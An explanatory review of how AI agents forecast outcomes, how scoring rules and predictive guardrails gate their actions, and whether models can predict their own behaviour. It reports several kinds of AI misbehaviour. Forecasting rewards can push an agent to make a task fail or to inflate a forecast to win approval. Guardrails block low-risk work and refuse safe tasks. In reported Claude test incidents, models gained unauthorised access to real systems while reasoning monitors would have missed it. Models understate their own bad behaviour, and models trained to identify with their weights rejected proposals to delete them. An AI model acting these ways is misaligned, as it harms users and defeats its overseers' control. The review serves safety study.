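Economists studied this problem before anyone trained language models to forecast. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) describes a firm that asks an expert to recommend an action and predict its outcome. Suppose the best action could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome. Under a multi-outcome version of the Brier score, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so an expert paid only for accuracy will recommend the bad action.

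They propose paying the expert with shares in the project, which are worth more the better the project does. The firm offers the shares at rising prices, and the expert buys until the next one costs more than the expert thinks it is worth, so the number bought reveals the value the expert expects. The expert must never be able to bet against the project, since that would make a bad recommendation profitable.

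The combined reward for an agent works the same way. Since Y is either 0 or 1, one can rewrite it, leaving out a constant, as

Y − k(c − Y)² = (1 − k + 2kc)Y − kc²

If an agent forecasts success with probability c, and k is the weight on forecast accuracy, its total reward is −kc² if it fails and 1 − k + 2kc higher if it succeeds. At k = 1 the difference is 2c, which is never negative. At k = 3, an agent that forecasts 5% gets 1.7 less if it succeeds than if it fails, so after making the forecast it is better off making sure that the task fails.

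Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that if a payment always gives the expert good reason to recommend the best action, it can reward honesty about that action's expected value, but not about other details of its outcome. This limit doesn't matter for a success forecast when the owner cares only about success, because the expected value is then the probability of success. It does matter for more detailed predictions. For example, an agent rewarded for predicting the full output of a test run has some reason to choose edits with predictable output. Training on the results of actions already taken, as RWML does, avoids this problem because the prediction can't change which action the agent took.

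A simpler approach is to use two models. One chooses the action and is rewarded only for success, while the other forecasts the result and is rewarded only for accuracy. The forecaster then cannot influence the action unless someone uses its forecasts to decide what to do.

### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

Lookahead agents use forecasts to choose actions, so their forecasts for the actions they reject are never tested. Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that this gives an expert a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy.

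The company runs a decision market, in which experts take turns revising a forecast for each option. It picks the option with the better forecast and pays each expert for how much they improved that option's forecast. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she earns 2/9 on average for her correction. The company ends up with the worse investment and doesn't find out that she lied about wind.

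Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The company also has to divide the score by the probability of choosing the option it took. If it takes an action with probability r and pays S/r when it does, the average payment is r × S/r = S, the same as if it had tested every action. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for all the questions if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

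The probability of taking the preferred action must be less than 1, though it can be very close. If an agent takes its second choice 5% of the time, the score for that choice is multiplied by 20, which makes the reward noisy. Random choice is also unacceptable for some actions, such as deleting a customer database. During training, a developer can often avoid the need for random choice by running every candidate action on a separate copy of the environment and scoring all the forecasts.

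#### When the agent wants approval

An agent rewarded for success also has an incentive to get permission to act. Suppose the owner allows an attempt only if the agent forecasts at least an 80% chance of success. An approved attempt earns Y − (c − Y)², where c is the forecast and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A refused attempt earns nothing. An agent with a 50% chance of success then earns 0.16 on average by forecasting 80%, but nothing by forecasting 50% honestly. This happens even though the reward is strictly proper when the forecast doesn't affect approval.

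*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that compensate an expert for decisions that go against the expert's interests. In that setting, the forecast can always be checked because the predicted event doesn't depend on the decision, but a refused repair has no result to check. The owner could still pay a flat 0.64 for every refused attempt, since claiming 80% earns more than that only if the true chance is above 80%. That removes the reason to exaggerate but gives the agent no reason to distinguish a 10% chance from a 70% one.

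#### Two forecasters in competition

Another solution uses two forecasters and no random choice. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast from either forecaster. Each forecaster earns its own accuracy score minus the other's. If one falsely calls wind hopeless, the other's honest forecast can still lead the company to choose wind, and the dishonest forecaster then scores lower. Steering the company toward a predictable action doesn't help either forecaster, because both are scored on the same result. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, that is, whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts.

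Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, note that the result assumes two forecasters with the same beliefs, and that the forecasters still have no positive reason to be honest about the actions not taken. They also address a different weakness: an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. In their example, someone is deciding whether to replace an old software system. The new system has a 75% chance of meeting its target and the old one 70%, so the new one looks better if the forecast covers only success or failure. But the new system has a 20% chance of a major failure, compared with 5% for the old. Using the values they assign to each outcome, the old system scores slightly higher, at 7.60 against 7.45.

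To bring out such distinctions, they let a second agent split the first agent's categories more finely, and they reward the second agent if the split changes the decision. The first agent loses if the decision changes, so it does best to give the simplest set of categories for which no further detail would change the decision. They tried this with language models that suggested a small set of tests to help a weaker model judge code.

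### Forecasts that change the result

A forecast can also affect the result it is about. Suppose the shop's owner gives the agent a whole afternoon for a repair if it forecasts at least a 50% chance of success, and only ten minutes otherwise. The agent succeeds 80% of the time with an afternoon and 5% of the time with ten minutes, so forecasts of 80% and 5% would both be correct. An agent rewarded only for accuracy earns 0.84 on average for the first forecast and about 0.95 for the second, so it does best by forecasting 5%, which makes failure likely. This can happen even if the forecaster doesn't choose any actions, as long as someone acts on its forecasts.

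*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome. The paper distinguishes predicting the consequences of an action from making a prediction in order to bring about a consequence. The predictor would learn to explain a fixed set of data, and its training would not depend on what happened after someone used its predictions. It could still predict how people would react to a forecast, but training would never have rewarded it for causing one reaction over another.

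The data would also distinguish facts from things people said. Most text would enter as a record that someone made a claim, so that the predictor would treat people's goals and opinions as evidence about those people rather than adopt them. Separate code that people can inspect would do any planning. Before that code released an answer or took an action, the predictor would estimate how much doing so would raise the odds of specified harms. If the increase was too large, the code would withhold the answer or action.

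Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the check, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in the training would favour them. The proof depends on that rarity, which they show is plausible but don't measure in a real system. They also set out requirements for separating facts from claims, but don't give a finished method for doing so. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a disinterested predictor could still fail to foresee that an edit to `parse_date` breaks the sales report.

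By this standard, Hathidara's online agent had a stake in the outcome, since its own actions produced the results used to score its forecasts. The offline experiments came closer to meeting it, because each recorded attempt had ended before the model stated a forecast. A developer could train a separate forecaster on such records. But if people act on its forecasts and the developer adds the results to the training data, forecasts that came true because people acted on them will look accurate, and training will reinforce them.

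## Using predictions to block, check or hand over an action

An agent that chooses among actions by their predicted outcomes takes the best one, even if every option looks harmful. To prevent this, a program called a gate can test the predicted outcome against a rule before the action runs. Depending on the result, the gate runs the action, returns it to the agent for revision, checks it another way (for example, on a copy of the system) or passes it to a person. Ranking actions only requires putting their predicted outcomes in the right order, but a gate needs a cutoff, which is useful only if a given score corresponds to about the same risk each time.

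### When to ask a person

Suppose the shop's agent is about to email corrected invoices to customers. Asking the owner to check them first costs 20, and sending wrong ones costs 1,000. If p is the chance that they are wrong, going ahead costs 1,000p on average, so the agent should ask when

1,000p > 20, or p > 0.02

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives the general rule that the agent should ask when its confidence that the action is right falls below 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error), which here is 98%.

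If the agent estimates a 1% risk when the true risk is 5%, it goes ahead and loses 50 on average, when asking would have lost only 20. The opposite mistake does less damage, because an agent that estimates 5% when the true risk is 1% loses 20 by asking to avoid an average loss of 10. Four percentage points is a small error for an agent's success forecast, and a short record of past work may not reveal it. An agent that does harm 5% of the time has an 8% chance of completing 50 actions without an incident.

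The person may also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies agents that can hand work to a more senior agent, includes this risk in the threshold. If there is still a 1% chance of wrong invoices after the owner's check, asking costs 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 30, and the agent should ask only when the risk of wrong invoices without asking is above 3%.

A developer can also set the cutoff from examples instead of assuming the model's probabilities are accurate. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a robot planner, KnowNo, that does this. A language model proposes several next actions and scores how likely each is to be what the user meant. The developers use example instructions with known answers to set the cutoff, so that the actions that pass include the right one with a probability the developers choose. If only one action passes,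 the robot executes it. Otherwise, it asks for help. The guarantee applies only if new instructions resemble the examples.

### Discarding actions that break a safety condition

Some gates use a safety condition instead of a probability. One prompt in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tells an agent to quit if none of its possible next actions is clearly safe. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), a program enforces a similar rule. The program simulates each candidate action three steps ahead, discards any that would break the safety condition within those steps, and picks the most useful of the rest. If none remain, the agent defers.

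Madapathi tested this without language models, on artificial systems of 10 or 20 linked variables. Each action set one variable, but the safety condition depended on another variable that the action affected indirectly, as an edit to `parse_date` affects the sales report. In a quarter of the episodes no action was safe, so the correct choice was to defer.

The score for unsafe outcomes is 0 for a planner that knows the true system and 1 for one that assumes actions change nothing. The best design, which learned a separate mechanism for each variable, scored 0.25 on the 10-variable systems, compared with 0.31 for the best conventional predictor, but this difference could be due to chance. On the 20-variable systems, the scores were 0.41 and 0.53. On one of the larger systems, the best design led to unsafe outcomes in 15% of episodes, compared with 6% for the planner that knew the system and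 30% for the one that assumed no change.

A predictor can fail because it mishandles the action or because it has learned the wrong rules for how changes spread. To separate the two, Madapathi had a program apply the action by setting the variable to its new value, so the predictor only had to work out what followed. On the 10-variable systems, this improved one conventional predictor's score from 0.49 to 0.38 and another's from 0.45 to 0.36 (lower is better). Mishandled actions therefore caused a good part of the errors, and a developer who knows what each action sets can remove those errors without retraining. Similarly, the shop's agent might misread its own edit, or it might not know that the sales report calls `parse_date`. Applying the edit to a copy of the code prevents the misreading but doesn't tell the agent about the sales report.

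An earlier version of the paper claimed a 36-fold reduction in safety violations, but Madapathi has withdrawn that claim. The model had learned no links between variables. It did well because the test only required knowing that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. A useful test of a gate therefore has to include indirect harm, where setting one variable causes harm by changing another.

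### Warning a robot before it moves

A robot can't wait several seconds for every prediction. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster predictor called DILLO. It uses the internal state of the robot's controller and the planned movement, without processing camera images itself. It describes what it predicts will happen and gives a positive or negative verdict. The smaller of its two versions takes 0.26 seconds per decision, compared with 3.7 seconds for an earlier system that simulates the result and has a vision-language model evaluate it.

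The controller proposes five movements, and the robot makes one that has a positive verdict. If all five verdicts are negative, the robot still makes one of the five so that it doesn't stall. DILLO can therefore influence which movement the robot makes but can't stop it from moving, so this rule would be a poor one for irreversible actions.

In simulation, the larger version raised success on seven of eight sets of tasks, by 3 to 15 percentage points, and lowered it by about one point on LIBERO-90, the most varied set. The average gain over all eight is 7.0 points. The paper's figure of 9.3 uses whichever version did better on each set and leaves out LIBERO-90. The largest gains are uncertain because they come from single tasks with 20 episodes each, so a 15-point gain is only three more successful episodes.

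The larger version's verdicts were right 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the tasks. On LIBERO-90, a moderate cutoff raised the success rate by 1.7%, but a stricter one rejected too many good movements and lowered it by 4.4%. Pappa and colleagues conclude that different tasks need different cutoffs.

### Using a prediction in place of a real run

A gate can also let an agent skip certain actions and rely on their predicted results. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLE-World* for agents that write programs to train machine learning models, where one run can take a long time. They trained a small model on about 497,000 past runs to read a program and predict its output, including any error message and the final score. On new programs for the 17 tasks in the training data, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best prompted model.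 On three new tasks, its predictions matched 53.3% of the time.

The agent actually runs a program when the predictor's confidence is below a cutoff. The cutoff is 0.50 for programs it predicts will succeed and either 0.56 or 0.83 for those it predicts will fail, depending on how the agent searches. Failing programs usually crash within seconds, so checking them takes little time, while successful ones train to the end. The agent never runs a program that is predicted to time out. It always runs one with a new best predicted score, because the final submission needs a real result.

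Across five versions of the agent, the gate cut real running time by 30% to 40%. The average leaderboard percentile changed by −0.9 to +4.7 points, and most of these changes could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, the gate reached a similar final result with 19% less running time than a gate that skipped runs at random, so the confidence scores helped in choosing which runs to skip.

A cutoff of 0.50 makes sense here because a wrong prediction only wastes effort. It would be far too low for deciding whether to email the invoices.

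### False alarms on computer-using agents

Developers have built similar gates, called predictive guardrails, for agents that operate computers and phones. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running, which breaks other software that depends on the old version. Its guardrail predicts the immediate and later effects of each action and checks them against a list of safety rules. It sends risky actions back to the agent with an explanation.

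On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the rules from 87% to 99%. The share of tasks the agent completed also rose, from 22% to 35%, so SafePred's explanations may have helped it find a better way to do the task. With weaker models as predictors, SafePred often wrongly flagged reasonable exploration as dangerous.

In a test on recorded steps, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. The best guardrail that judged actions without predicting their effects wrongly flagged 2.5% and was nearly as accurate overall. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 4.5% per action would interrupt 84% of safe 40-step tasks at least once. When harmful actions are rare, most alarms may also be false. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are harmful and a guardrail catches nine of them. At a 4.5% false alarm rate, it also flags about 45 safe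 actions, so about five out of six alarms are false.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (*DreamGuard*, 2026) trained a small network to score the risk at each step, taking earlier steps into account. The guardrail uses this score to allow, hold or block the action. They set the cutoffs using safe runs, so that only a small share of those runs would set off an alarm. They also tested SafePred. In the table, a catch is an unsafe run in which the guardrail intervened, and a false alarm is a safe run in which it intervened. All figures are percentages.

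| Benchmark | DreamGuard, catches | DreamGuard, false alarms | SafePred, catches | SafePred, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3 | 3.7 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 29.4 | 33.5 | 5.1 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2 | 13.6 | 37.5 | 1.2 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 30.8 |

DreamGuard's training data and cutoffs came from SafetyDrift. With the same cutoffs, its false alarm rate was eight times higher on AgentDojo than on SafetyDrift. The SafetyDrift result is itself uncertain, because its percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests the test may have included only 27 runs of each kind. SafePred did much worse than in its own paper, and on two benchmarks it flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. These tests used different tasks and scored whole runs, so they don't contradict the earlier results, but they suggest that a guardrail's accuracy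 on one benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

For phones, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, predict the next screen and have the agent refuse the task if an action looks unsafe. Their predictor caught 79% of 102 unsafe recorded sessions. Its precision was 0.664, which means that it also flagged about 41 of the 102 safe ones. They summarise the trade-off in live tasks as

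cost = α × share of high-risk tasks completed + (1 − α) × share of low-risk tasks refused

Results for a GPT-5.1 agent imply that SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks completed from 37% to 13%, but raised the share of low-risk tasks refused from 1% to 22%. The weighted average of these two rates fell from 0.301 to 0.145 when completing a high-risk task counted as four times as bad as refusing a low-risk one (α = 0.8), but only from 0.192 to 0.173 when the two counted equally.

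### Advice or enforcement

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could request a prediction, and agents with an enforced gate. When the gate blocked an action, the agent had to revise it and submit the new version for another check. The table shows scores out of 100 on digital office work.

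| Model | Safety, none | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Completion, none | Completion, advice | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The enforced gate made all four models safer here, but two of them completed noticeably less work. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without a gate. Advice lowered the safety score for two models. In simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20% to 33%, but the share fell for the other three models.

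A high safety score can also come from blocking useful work, because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the content of the predictions, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 while its completion score fell to 13.7.

Qwen did no better when the gate used the actual result of the next step, found by trying each action in a separate copy, instead of a prediction. It scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion. An action can be harmless by itself and still lead to harm several steps later. In tests on recorded runs, several predictors missed many more risks beyond the first step, but their overall accuracy sometimes stayed about the same because most actions were safe.

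### When the agent is wrong about its situation

An agent's prediction of harm also depends on whether it believes its environment is real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.

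Anthropic had suggested in July that the models did this because they believed the systems were simulated. The September assessment instead attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

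Suppose an action is harmless in a simulation but certain to do damage on a real system. The chance of harm is then the chance that the system is real. With the costs from the invoice example, an agent should ask a person unless it is more than 98% sure that it is in a simulation. If it becomes that sure without good evidence, it won't ask, however accurately it predicts what its commands will do.

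A second model may make the same mistake as the agent if it relies on the agent's account. Anthropic found that monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

In that incident, clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. This favours a gate that the agent can't override and that doesn't rely on the agent for information. For example, before the shop's agent deletes any records, a separate program could look up whether the database is live or a test copy.

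## Whether models can predict their own behaviour

An agent that predicted the software perfectly could still be wrong about its own behaviour. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "If the sales report test fails, I will stop and ask." The code determines whether the test fails, but not whether the agent then stops, tries another repair or deletes the test.

An agent's prediction about itself, such as "I will stop and ask", can come true because the agent knows how it tends to behave, or because the prediction stays in the agent's history and the agent later follows it. The essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* bases a theory of agency on the second possibility. It treats an action as a kind of belief that a predictor makes true by holding it, such as "I grab that glass of water" but not "the sun will rise". On this view, "I will stop and ask" is closer to a decision than a forecast.

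Most experiments on self-prediction measure only whether a model knows how it will behave. The model predicts in one conversation and acts in others, where it can't see its prediction. A model that does badly on these tests might still follow a plan it wrote earlier in the same conversation, so researchers need separate tests to find out whether what a model writes before acting changes what it does.

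Researchers also ask whether a model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not have. Without privileged access, a model could still describe itself accurately, but another model with the same evidence could predict its behaviour equally well.

### A model against a rival trained on its behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of short answers they had not yet given. In a typical question, the model saw an unfinished sentence and had to predict the second character of its own continuation. In others, it had to predict whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to make each prediction without writing out any reasoning.

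Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour each, and trained each model on the same number of examples of the other's behaviour. They then tested the models' predictions on new sets of tasks with the same kinds of question. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

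In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

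Before fine-tuning, however, GPT-4o scored only 32.6%, and the models did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. The trained models also failed to beat that program when predicting features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. The training did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

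In one test, which resembles a contingency, the model had to predict whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer. Llama's predictions about itself were useful, with 74.5% correct, well above the 50% baseline. But GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, at 76.5%, so the test gave no evidence that Llama has privileged access to its own behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out its answer and then reporting the property it was asked about. That would explain the failures on longer outputs, since a model can't work out a whole review in the computation that produces one word. An agent reads the error message from a failed test and reasons about it before responding, so its response would probably be hard to predict for the same reason.

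### Asking the same question about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested forecasts of how often a model does something across many situations. Their nine evaluations covered:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving in to a user who insists on a wrong answer
- choosing wrong answers that earn more points
- lying under pressure
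- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a demanding customer
- handing such a customer over to a person
- harmful acts such as blackmail

Each evaluation has several conditions, and the model predicts a rate for each one. In the test of giving in to users, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. The model's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0.

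The study covered six small and medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It ran the larger three with and without reasoning and counted each version as a separate model, for a total of twelve. The table gives average correlations across all evaluations with usable data.

| Information given | Who answers, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
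| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
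| The exact test items | The other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| None | No one; the average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

More information made the forecasts better, but asking a model about itself never gave the best result.

#### What each control rules out

The question about AI agents in general differs from the question about the model itself only in its subject; the information given is the same. If a model knew its own tendencies, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general. With the exact items, the answers about itself did slightly worse, by 0.03 (95% interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better).

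Using the other models' answers tests whether a model's account of itself is specific to that model. The correlation of 0.35 somewhat overstates how well those answers match the model's behaviour, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their random errors. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also compared each model's answers with the behaviour of every model separately. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the others, so they described the other models almost as well.

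Claude Sonnet 4 made better forecasts from a model's past record than the model did from the same record, but Claude might simply be better at reading such records. As a third control, the researchers had each of the six smaller models make forecasts from the records of all six. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model used its own record and 0.25 when it used another's.

These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's behaviour the other models' behaviour fails to explain:

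model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measurements. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. They estimate about 4% for exam accuracy, where the models mostly found the same subjects hard, and up to 97% for breaking the airline's rules.

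The test of demographic bias is especially informative because about three quarters of the variation was specific to the model, and the model had all the relevant information before forecasting. But the correlation was 0.26 whether the question was about the model itself or about AI agents in general.

Self-predictions may still contain a little information of their own. When the models saw the exact items, their self-predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with the part of their behaviour that the other models' average didn't predict. But some of this correlation could come from reading the items well, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

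Larger models' self-reports weren't clearly better. On the four evaluations Blandfort and Pawar used to compare larger and smaller models, the larger models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher, with an interval from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a modest improvement is still possible.

#### What the models saw on agentic tasks

The evidence is weaker for agents. In the four evaluations with agentic tasks, a model given "the exact items" saw only the opening state, and had to forecast a long exchange without seeing what the customer would say or the tools would return. It could therefore score low because it failed to foresee the exchange, even if it knew how it would react at each point. The shop's agent would know more, because it states its contingency after reading the code.

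The evaluation closest to testing a prediction like "I will stop and ask" measured how often an airline agent handed a customer over to a person. Models underestimated how often they would do this by an average of 38 percentage points when working from a description and 17 points when they saw the opening state. In the second case, their predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with their behaviour, but each model's score is based on only seven conditions.

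### The self-flattering bias

Models made more favourable predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when given the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

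The more flattering answer was sometimes more accurate. For choosing wrong answers that score higher, the self-reports were on average 2 points too low, while the answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents in general removed most of the average understatement when the models saw the exact items. But the typical error was about the same, at 24 points compared with 23 for self-predictions.

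Part of the difference may arise because the two questions seem to call for different kinds of answer. "Would you give in?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", which the researchers record as a rate of zero. A question about a typical assistant invites an estimate. Blandfort and Pawar compared the smaller models' answers item by item. In 27% of the pairs, the rate was zero for the model itself and higher for AI agents in general, while only 3% showed the reverse. "I will stop and ask" is also a statement of policy, so an owner who wants a forecast could instead ask how many times out of 100 the agent would stop.

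Some models never used a forbidden tool in any of the conditions tested, so "I would never do that" was true of them. But when asked about themselves from a description, every model gave the same denial, including those that did use the tool, so an owner couldn't use it to tell which models to trust. The main scores exclude the models that never used the tool, because a correlation is undefined when the behaviour never varies.

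### Why fine-tuning moved the behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach self-knowledge. They gave each of four models a record of how often it answered "yes" to various kinds of question, and trained it to state those rates. They then tested the models' predictions on kinds of question left out of the training. The measure was how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no".

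The predictions improved, but the training also changed how the models answered. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its behaviour before training (0.95) than with its behaviour afterwards (0.85). For Gemma-4-31B, which changed little, both correlations were about 0.95. The results for Llama-3.3-70B are harder to interpret, because Blandfort and Pawar write that it changed most and that its predictions partly described its earlier behaviour, but in their table the predictions correlate more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old (0.74).

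A likely reason for the change is that the same weights produce both the model's behaviour and its statements about that behaviour, so training on the statements can also alter the behaviour. For example, Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, excluding any dialogue that mentioned preferences, intentions or actions. Models that had learned "I am my weights" rejected proposals to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before the training.

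A developer could repeat the process, measuring the new behaviour and training on it until the model's predictions match its behaviour. Even then, the training might not improve other kinds of forecast. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four models, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also improved on single answers, but did not consistently improve on broader forecasts.

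The researchers suggest that a model computes something close to its next answer when it reads a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report a property of that answer. No single computation produces the rate of a behaviour across many situations, so the model may only be able to memorise such rates, one kind of situation at a time. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers did not look inside the models to test it.

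### Signs of privileged access without training

In March 2026, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues) reached a more favourable conclusion using Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks that involved no fine-tuning. Models had to predict a particular word of their coming answer, predict their choice in an ethical dilemma, identify which prompt had produced a text they wrote, and guess a secret word from clues they had written. On average, a model was more accurate about its own behaviour than other models were (p = 0.021).

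The dilemma task comes closest to a contingency. The model read a dilemma with two options and forecast, without written reasoning, how likely it would be to choose each one after reasoning step by step. Naphade and colleagues compared the forecast with the model's actual choices after reasoning, and with the probabilities it gave when asked to decide immediately. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate probabilities were, which suggests it could partly anticipate how reasoning would change its choices.

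Another possible explanation is that the forecasting prompt made GPT-5.2 consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, spread its attention over more of the text when forecasting, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. Asking GPT-5.2 to forecast what a typical AI model would choose after careful reasoning would help distinguish self-knowledge from more careful thinking.

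The comparison between models is also looser than the one in *Looking Inward*, because the other models had no training on the behaviour they were predicting. The scores in the results table are puzzling too. The row labelled "Self Introspection" averages 64.2%, which is lower than the averages for five of the ten models listed, and the table doesn't show how that row relates to the others.

### Similar models and clues in the input

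A model can also predict itself well because its guesses about anything tend to resemble its own behaviour. Suppose two models would complete a sentence with the word "river", and a third would write "lake". If the first model guesses "river" whenever it is asked how a model would complete the sentence, it will be right about itself and the second model but wrong about the third. Comparing its accuracy about itself only with its accuracy about the third would make it seem to have privileged access.

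Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection to *Looking Inward*, which controlled for training on the behaviour but not for how alike the models were. They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For each pair of sentences, they measured the model's actual preference as

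log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. A model with privileged access should give answers that match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model.

In a grammar test by Song and colleagues, models' answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. After accounting for similarity, the researchers found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. An experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result. In the grammar test, the average correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

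This shows that a model's answers about language are a poor guide to the probabilities it uses when writing. It is weaker evidence about self-prediction, because a question such as "Which sentence is better English?" is about English and gives a model no particular reason to report its own probabilities, even if it has access to them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

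Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examined another kind of apparent evidence that models can access their own internal states. In earlier studies, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's internal activity as it read them, and the model learned to predict the labels from examples. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels about as well from the input words alone. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

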